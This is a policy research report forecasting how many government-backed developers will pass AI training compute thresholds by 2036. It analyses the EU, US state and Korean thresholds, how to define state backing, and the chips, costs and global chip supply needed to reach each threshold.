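# How many state-backed actors will cross AI training compute thresholds by 2036

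## What compute thresholds are and who counts as a state-backed actor

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or regulation, above which a developer training an AI model takes on extra duties toward a regulator. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have adopted such thresholds. The developers above them have so far been mostly private and mostly American companies, but governments have begun to buy the same chips and pay for their own models. How many governments will pass the thresholds by 2036 depends on hardware, money and intention, and also a good deal on what one counts.

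A modern AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, from hundreds of millions to trillions of them. During training, computers feed the model text, images or other data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one long series of these adjustments, and for a large model it uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The run usually starts with pre-training, which builds general ability from a large amount of data, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller, more selective set.

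Every adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In these laws, FLOP measure the total amount of computation. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, from early 2025.

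### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which they would presumably regulate directly if they could. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this is impractical because models have so many uses that no one can precisely list the capabilities that matter. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into a single number that a developer can calculate fairly easily.

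A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because large runs require planning and reserving chips in advance. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. The EU makes use of these early estimates by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training has begun.

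Compute thresholds also appeal because the cost of reaching them keeps small developers out of scope. Epoch AI cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and estimates that the run used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Few university groups can spend that much, but many governments can.

Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI tested the relationship by taking models with known training compute, withholding the figure for one at a time, and estimating it from the model's benchmark scores. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-v2, which was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Regulators can therefore use compute to separate a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^25, but they can infer little about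 how two models just either side of a threshold differ in capability. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy.

### The thresholds in law

The EU has two thresholds, a lower one for general-purpose models and a higher one for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The American states and South Korea set their thresholds at ten times the EU's higher one.

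| Law | Threshold | Further condition | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (Commission guideline) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | Must be a general-purpose model | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
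| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar revenue test, after amendment | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, as enacted |
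| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP (set by decree) | Further criteria in the decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; keep a risk-management system | 22 January 2026 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

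The EU has kept its upper threshold at 10^25 despite calls to change it. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, whenever that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, though tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Council and Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The package did not change the threshold, which is still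 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The American thresholds have a different weakness, which is federal hostility to state AI laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill in July 2025, and that an executive order in December 2025 set out to limit or preempt state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override such a statute and a court can strike it down. A forecast that relies on the Californian or New York threshold for ten years therefore also depends on federal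 politics.

Under the rebuttable presumption in the EU row, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is taken to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider may argue that its model lacks them, but it bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the European Commission decides, and it cannot rely on safety measures it has taken or plans to take. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, and it will consider how far above the threshold a model lies. A national model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a reasonable case in a year when the leading models use many times as much, and its developer could avoid the duties despite crossing the threshold.

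### What goes into the total

The EU's upper threshold applies to cumulative compute, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must include the compute used to generate all 100. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that taught the staff something but contributed nothing directly to the model. Providers are allowed a 30% error in their estimates. For models below the systemic-risk tier, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.

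In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing "parent" model. Under the guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the parent. This exclusion could matter a great deal to latecomers, because a national laboratory could distil a foreign model trained with 10^26 FLOP and report only the much smaller amount of compute it used itself. By contrast, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the later amendments, also covered certain models distilled from a frontier model.

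Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a ministry that continued its training would become a provider after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 3.3 × 10^24. In either case, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. An actor in Europe can therefore take on the duties for systemic-risk models after using only a third of the 10^25 FLOP that defines them.

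California's statute also counts the original run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but as worded it treats a person as a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Under that wording, someone who lightly adapts a very large open-weight model does not qualify. This approach is better for counting actors, since the question is who can carry out a training run of a given size. An actor's total in this report is therefore the compute that it, or a contractor working for it, has put into a model, excluding compute inherited from someone else's model.

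The count should exclude models that do only one thing, even if their training compute exceeds a threshold. Public institutions run large computations for weather and physics, and some of these now involve AI training. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, which falls outside the rules for general-purpose models because it only models weather.

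### Four kinds of state-backed actor

The EU Act has no category for state-backed developers, but its definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", leaving aside any exemptions for governments. For this forecast, a state-backed actor is a government body, a firm that the state owns or controls, or a private developer whose large training runs depend on public money or public chips.

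The clearest example of a state-backed actor is a government laboratory, a public institute that trains models itself. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is one, and AI Singapore, the national program behind SEA-LION, is close to it. A state-owned champion is a commercial company under state ownership or control, such as the oil company Saudi Aramco. A subsidized private developer has private owners but pays for its large training runs with grants, state investment or guaranteed public purchases. The last kind, a private developer on public chips, may receive no cash. The Indian government, for instance, has allotted chips to the start-up Sarvam AI.

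In this definition, a run "depends" on public support if the developer could not have carried it out at that size without the support. This is hard to apply because it takes judgment, and outsiders often lack the accounts they would need to judge well. Looser tests are still worse, as applying them to real developers shows. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The list does not cover ownership, so the classification below draws on what is publicly known about each company.

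| Test for state backing | Developers added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratories only | None | 0 |
| Also firms the state owns or controls | Saudi Aramco | 1 |
| Also private firms with notable state funding or subsidy | Zhipu, Huawei | 3 |
| Also private firms in which a home-state body holds a small stake | Mistral, ByteDance | 5 |
| Also firms with a 2025 US Defense Department contract for frontier AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | 9 |

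The count ranges from zero to nine out of twelve, depending only on the definition of "state-backed". The definition in the last row is too broad to be useful, because a government that buys a service from OpenAI did not cause the company to exist by doing so. The definition in the fourth row is almost as unhelpful. France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral, but private investors supplied most of the company's capital. Mistral also used Leonardo, a publicly owned European supercomputer, in its early days for a small model far below 10^25 FLOP, but that does not make a later, larger run state-backed.

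As of mid-2025, the dependence test gives one clear state-backed actor, Aramco, and one borderline case, Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models. Zhipu is borderline because its investors include both Chinese local-government funds and the companies Alibaba and Tencent. Huawei probably does not count, because a company with yearly revenue above $100 billion can pay for a run of this size regardless of the subsidies it receives.

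Even the clear case, Aramco's Metabrain, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but marks the estimate as low-precision. If the true figure were 30% lower, which is within the margin of error the EU allows providers, the model would fall below the threshold. Huawei's Pangu Ultra has the same estimate, and Zhipu's first GLM-4 is estimated at 1.2 × 10^25. Only GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25, is well above the threshold, and its estimate is also low-precision. State-linked developers have clustered just above the threshold, where compute is least informative about capability and a small revision changes the count.

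The state-backed models also drop out if the threshold rises. Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and neither is state-backed. State-backed models also drop out under a frontier-relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) examines a version that catches every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Based on Grok-3, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, which is above every available estimate for the Saudi, Chinese and French models.

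A joint European project counts as one actor even if several governments pay for its one supercomputer and one model, because counting each government could turn a single run into a dozen actors. This fits the Commission's guidelines, under which the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider. The project also counts once in any tally of states, because no single member could order the run alone. Two laboratories in the same country count as two actors if each decides on its own runs and has its own claim on the chips.

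A data center's location is a poor guide to whether a state backs the developer using it. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI's Stargate project, a program of very large data centers, extends through partnerships to the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, India and other countries. A data center in India gives that country a state-backed actor only if an Indian public body, or a developer it supports, can claim enough of the computing capacity to train a large model.

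### Could cross, expected to cross, has crossed

Forecasts about national AI often confuse being able to train a model of a given size with having trained one, so it helps to separate three counts. The first is the number of actors that could cross a threshold, meaning they control enough chips to finish a training run of that size in a reasonable time. The second is the number that have completed such a run. The third is the expected number, which weights each actor that could cross by its chance of completing a run by a given date.

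Suppose six governments own enough chips for a training run above the threshold, none has completed one, and each has a one-in-three chance of doing so by 2030. Sources could correctly report six governments able to cross, two expected to cross by 2030, or zero that have crossed. An expected count of two doesn't mean that exactly two is very likely. A chip shortage or a good free model from abroad would affect every program at once, which makes both zero and five more plausible than they would be if each program's chances were independent.

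The first count is the easiest to inflate. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, counts public or public-private AI supercomputers by region: 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America, 27 in the rest of East Asia and the Pacific, 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa and 2 in South Asia. These 210 machines represent far fewer actors, since one government may own many of them. Hundreds of research groups may also share one machine, each with a small share of its time. The figures do not show which machines are large enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

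The third count is difficult because the evidence is incomplete. Epoch AI's 33 models included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time. Under a strict reading, it had not yet crossed the threshold, although the EU's rules can require developers to notify before a training run starts. Another 22 models probably fell below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. The list covers only publicly disclosed models, so a model that a defense ministry trained in secret would not appear in any of these figures. The count of actors known to have crossed is therefore a minimum as far as secret programs go.

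Counting models, developers or states gives three different totals. Those 33 models came from 12 developers in four countries: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI accounted for eight. Successful developers keep releasing models, so the number of models can rise steeply while the number of states stays the same. Most published forecasts, including Kumar and Manning's, are forecasts of the number of models, not of how many governments will have one.

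The number of regulated models is a separate count. Kumar and Manning note that the EU will not apply its rules to a model offered only in China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. Some companies may also avoid releasing a model in a market where it would trigger duties. Firms that modify existing models can become providers too, which could raise the number. For state-backed actors, the exclusion of models not offered in the EU is probably the largest, because a government can train a model for use at home and never offer it in Europe.

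## The chips, time and money needed to cross each threshold

To say how many chips a government needs before it could cross a threshold, one has to convert hardware into FLOP. There are two standard estimates, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, explains both. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP per second its manufacturer quotes for ideal conditions. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Large runs typically reach only 30 to 50% because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another.

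The other estimate starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and if the developer trains on a text twice, its tokens count twice. Active parameters are those that the model uses for any one token, which in a "dense" model means all of them. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few blocks. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

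Epoch AI prefers the second formula when it has the details, because the first, the hardware formula, usually requires a guess about utilization. One of its analyses of training compute had utilization estimates for only 22 models. But the hardware formula is more useful for a forecast about governments, since a ministry will announce its chips long before anyone knows what model it will train on them.

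### From one chip to each threshold

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one H100 performs

9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing each threshold by this figure gives the number of chips. No law yet uses 10^27, but the American and South Korean thresholds would reach it if legislators raised them tenfold.

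| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Purchase | Rental for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | $0.7–1.4 million | $0.2 million | 0.04 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $70–140 million | $19–25 million | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $0.7–1.4 billion | $190–250 million | 40 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $7–14 billion | $1.9–2.5 billion | 400 MW |

The purchase column uses Epoch AI's range of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, which includes each chip's share of the servers and networking. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) likewise defines a cluster's acquisition cost as the cost of the chips, other server hardware, switches and cables. The building, grid connection and staff are additional costs.

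The table uses two rental prices from mid-October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. By 28 November, the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and the newer B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but cost more than three times as much to rent, so the H100 was the cheaper source of FLOP for anyone who could find enough of them in one place.

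Buying an H100 costs as much as renting one for 11 to 22 months at $2.95 an hour. A government that wants a single model should therefore rent, and one that wants a new model every year should probably buy.

The power figures use Epoch AI's method. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.82, and cooling and other losses in an efficient building add another 8%, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Electricity is cheap by comparison, at about $1 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP if power costs $110 per megawatt-hour.

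A government willing to train for longer than the 100 days assumed above would need fewer chips. Over a full year, about 800 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP and about 8,000 could reach 10^26. Commercial developers have good reason to avoid such long runs, since a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentions competitive product cycles as one pressure toward shorter runs, but says runs could exceed a year if developers came to expect slower progress or slowing investment. A ministry that wants a model for its own language and civil service faces less pressure from rivals, although its model will be a year out of date when training ends.

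### Testing the formulas on a Korean model

South Korea offers an unusually good check, because one of the companies in its national program published enough detail for both formulas. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The second formula gives

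6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a fifth of the EU's upper threshold.

SK Telecom used Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. It started with 1,024 chips, went up to 1,536 after several days, and trained for about 73 days in all. A total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would imply a utilization of 31% if it had used 1,024 chips throughout, or 21% if it had used 1,536. SK Telecom added the extra chips early, so the actual utilization must be close to 21%.

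The company had budgeted for a much higher speed of 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second from each chip, or 39% of peak, almost exactly the figure assumed for the table above. Its baseline configuration reached less than 10%, because the engineers had spread the model's experts over groups of 32 chips and the network between the servers was too slow for this. Using groups of eight instead and dividing the model's layers differently nearly tripled the speed, and further changes brought it to 31% of peak in a test on 64 servers. The test used short texts, while the full run also included stages with much longer ones, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. Interruptions may explain more. SK Telecom made up for the shortfall by adding the 512 extra chips.

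SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) provides a second test. A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1, also has 33 billion active parameters. The company pre-trained it on about 8.2 trillion tokens, using 512 B200s for about 70 days. That works out to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, at 23% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Each B200 did about two and a half times as much computation per day as each H200 had done for A.X K1, almost entirely because the B200 is a faster chip. Renting the 512 B200s for 70 days would cost about $8 million at the late-November rate.

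Two runs by one company are thin evidence, but they are relevant because most governments in the count will be working with teams that have never trained a model of this size. At 21% utilization, the 2,900 chips in the table would need about 190 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and finishing in 100 days would take about 5,500 chips. I would therefore not assume that an actor can cross 10^25 just because it owns 3,000 H100s and can run them for three months.

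Uncertainty about utilization also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who has crossed a threshold. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have a 90% interval of a factor of three in each direction, so a model estimated at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 to train.

### Could Brazil or Mexico afford it?

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) applies the hardware formula to two middle-income countries. It fixes the training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took, and varies the chip (the H100 or the older A100) and the duration (90 or 150 days). It compares each combination with three limits: 50,000 chips, a ceiling under American export controls; 10 megawatts, above which an urban site usually needs a high-voltage connection; and $52 million,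 a budget modeled on the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet program.

Every combination passed. The project cost about $14 million over 90 days and $8 million over 150 days with H100s, and about $32 million and $20 million with A100s. Electricity cost at most $0.4 million. Malagon and colleagues conclude that such countries can afford a usable model well short of the frontier, that chip efficiency determines the cost, and that governments should treat a longer schedule as a policy tool.

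The study's cost estimates are too low because it assumes the H100's 8-bit peak speed, which is double its 16-bit peak, and 55% utilization. These assumptions give each H100 more than three and a half times the best speed SK Telecom measured on its H200s, also with 8-bit arithmetic. The study also contains minor errors. Its own formula gives about 350 H100s for 90 days and 210 for 150 days, but the text assigns the 350 to the longer schedule, and its costs for Brazil are slightly below those for Mexico despite a 16% import duty.

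With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the 90-day run needs about 975 H100s, which at the study's prices cost $42 million in Mexico and $49 million in Brazil. Both still fit the budget. At SK Telecom's 21% utilization, the 90-day run costs about $80 million in Mexico, and only the 150-day run in Mexico, at about $48 million, stays within the budget. The case for affordability still holds, but narrowly, and the advice about longer schedules looks better than it did in the original study.

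The study's finding about chips is less reliable because it compares the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic with the A100 in 16-bit. It does this because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. With both chips in 16-bit, the H100 is about 3.2 times as fast at 2.75 times the price, so the saving per FLOP falls from more than half to about 13%.

A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP falls short of the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its budget could buy enough chips to cross it. In Mexico, $52 million buys about 1,200 H100s at the study's prices. These would reach 10^25 FLOP in eight months at 40% utilization, or in about 15 months at 21%.

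### What the formulas leave out

Number formats cause the most confusion, because the same chip's quoted speed can double when the format changes. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so on paper a government that trains in 8-bit arithmetic needs half the chips in the table. In practice, switching to 8-bit raised SK Telecom's speed by only about 11%, presumably because something other than arithmetic was limiting it.

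Hardware failures matter more as clusters grow. In an ordinary run, one broken chip can stop all the others, and the developer has to restart from the last saved copy and loses any work done since. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, runs for five years between faults, a cluster of 2,900 chips has a fault every 15 hours, one of 29,000 every hour and a half, and one of 290,000 every nine minutes. A team that can handle faults by hand in the smallest cluster needs automatic recovery in the largest. The fixed 40% in the table is therefore more optimistic for the higher thresholds than for the lower ones.

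Reinforcement learning after pre-training makes the second formula less reliable. Generating attempts at a task takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, and a count of training tokens misses any attempts the developer discards. Chips also tend to run at low utilization during generation, because the model produces tokens one after another. The effect is probably small for A.X K2, since post-training added only about 0.3 trillion tokens to the 8.2 trillion of pre-training. It could be large for a government that starts from a modest base model and relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

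Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that estimates of training compute cover the final version of a system, not the experiments that led to it. A laboratory may use more compute on those experiments than on the final version. If it uses twice as much, a model of 10^25 FLOP takes 21 million chip-hours in total instead of 7 million, and the rent at $2.95 an hour rises from $21 million to $62 million.

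Latecomers can avoid much of this expense by copying published work. SK Telecom took the learning rate for A.X K1 from published scaling laws and much of the design from DeepSeek and other open developers. It tested its choices on a small model with 3 billion active parameters and finished A.X K1 in about four months, more than half of which went to the main training run. Any government with competent engineers can do the same, as long as the leading open developers keep publishing.

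### Renting chips and spreading them out

A government that rents chips doesn't have to buy them, build a data center or secure a grid connection, but it still needs thousands of chips on one fast network for several months, and such clusters are not always available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Supply has since improved in places. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe some developers rented too much.

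An actor that rents chips also depends on the government with power over whoever owns them. The United States has moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). In counting the actors that could cross a threshold, a signed contract for a dedicated cluster is nearly as good as ownership if the renter has friendly relations with Washington, and much worse if it does not. Having enough money to rent chips at the hourly price should not count at all.

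A government could instead join up several small sites, but they would need fast connections to train a model together. In ordinary training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, work through different parts of the data, and combine their adjustments after every step. A.X K1's training processed about 75 million tokens per step, so each step took roughly 47 seconds. At two bytes for each of the model's 519 billion parameters, the adjustments come to about a terabyte. Two sites sharing the run would have to exchange that terabyte within each step, which requires a connection of about 180 gigabits per second. Dedicated fiber between two data centers can carry this, but an ordinary internet connection can't.

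Other methods need far less bandwidth. In DiLoCo, a technique from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the connection in the Korean example could be 500 times slower, well under one gigabit per second. The copies diverge between exchanges, which may reduce quality somewhat, and each site still needs enough chips to hold a complete copy. SK Telecom's layout used 128 chips for each copy of A.X K1, a number many public research centers could afford. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because the sites that generate attempts at tasks only need to send back text and occasionally receive an updated model.

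How much a government gains from renting a site abroad or linking smaller ones at home depends on the threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP draws about 4 megawatts, less than half of what Malagon and colleagues assume an urban site can draw without a high-voltage connection, so it doesn't need a large national site. A run of 10^26 FLOP draws 40 megawatts, and a government without a site of that size could rent one abroad or link four or five smaller ones at home. For 10^27 FLOP, it would have to link about forty smaller sites and would still need to obtain 290,000 chips.

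## How many AI chips exist, where they go and who may buy them

The world has far more than 290,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this figure to 8 January 2026. By May, the estimate for the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

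Chip makers don't publish complete sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue, typical prices, analysts' reports and company statements. Most of the 90% intervals in *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The data cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and don't account for retired chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so most of the chips are new and retirements have mattered little so far.

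Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia's chips make up somewhat over 60% of the total, which suggests that all makers will add about 35 million this year and that the stock will reach around 55 million by the end of the year.

### Owners, users and countries

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They use only part of it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, mostly these five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025. The last column below divides those estimates by the 29,000 H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

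| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Runs of 10^26 FLOP that would fit in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 60 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 41 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 34 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 21 |

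The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 30% of all chips sold and probably less than half of those running. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and many other uses.

The split by country is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without tracking their location, so chips in a Microsoft data center in Asia count only as Microsoft's, and its estimates for China omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's separate database of data centers records locations, but it covered only an estimated 44% of global compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the large sites in it are American, and the main foreign examples Epoch AI names are two in Malaysia.

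The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United* (2026) that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%. It puts China's at about 5% measured in H100-equivalents but 11.5% measured in electrical power, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Subtracting the American and Chinese shares leaves 13% to 20% for all other countries, including Europe, though this range is rough because it mixes estimates made in different ways. American companies also control a good deal of this remainder. Most American chip exports go to data centers that American firms build abroad, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a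 New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

The total supply of chips does not rule out many crossings at 10^26 FLOP. If organizations outside the United States and China controlled just 5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents counted in January, they would have 750,000. In 100 days, these could complete about 25 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 13 at the 21% utilization that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1.

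Dividing those chips among many countries may leave each with too few for a 10^26 FLOP run. If 30 countries shared the 750,000 chips equally, each would have 25,000, slightly too few to finish such a run in 100 days even if it used them for nothing else. In practice, each country would use most of its chips for other things. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A country that could spare a tenth of its 25,000 chips for one large run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. If three countries shared the 750,000 chips equally, a tenth of each country's share would reach 10^26 in about four months.

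### What limits production

Every leading AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked to move data quickly. It also needs advanced packaging to connect the two with dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the HBM.

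A shortage of any one input limits how many chips can be made, and the scarcest input has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory then became the constraint, and by the second half of 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four companies used only about 11% of advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs from which dies are cut), because phones and computers use them too. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

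SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm cited by IFP, estimates that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's output of 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave little more to shift from other products. Newer AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, depend on that process. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could produce.

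TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because earlier booms had left them with too many factories. They are now investing more, but CNAS notes that a new logic plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC has sold all the capacity of one planned Arizona plant before starting construction. Its chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. More recently, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

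In a shortage, customers who order early and have long purchasing records get their chips first. Nvidia booked more than half of TSMC's packaging output for 2026. TSMC also reserves capacity for Apple, at lower prices, because Apple's demand has been reliable for years. Google ordered too little capacity, and analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 chip production from four million to three million. A ministry placing its first order is unlikely to be served first if even Google has to wait.

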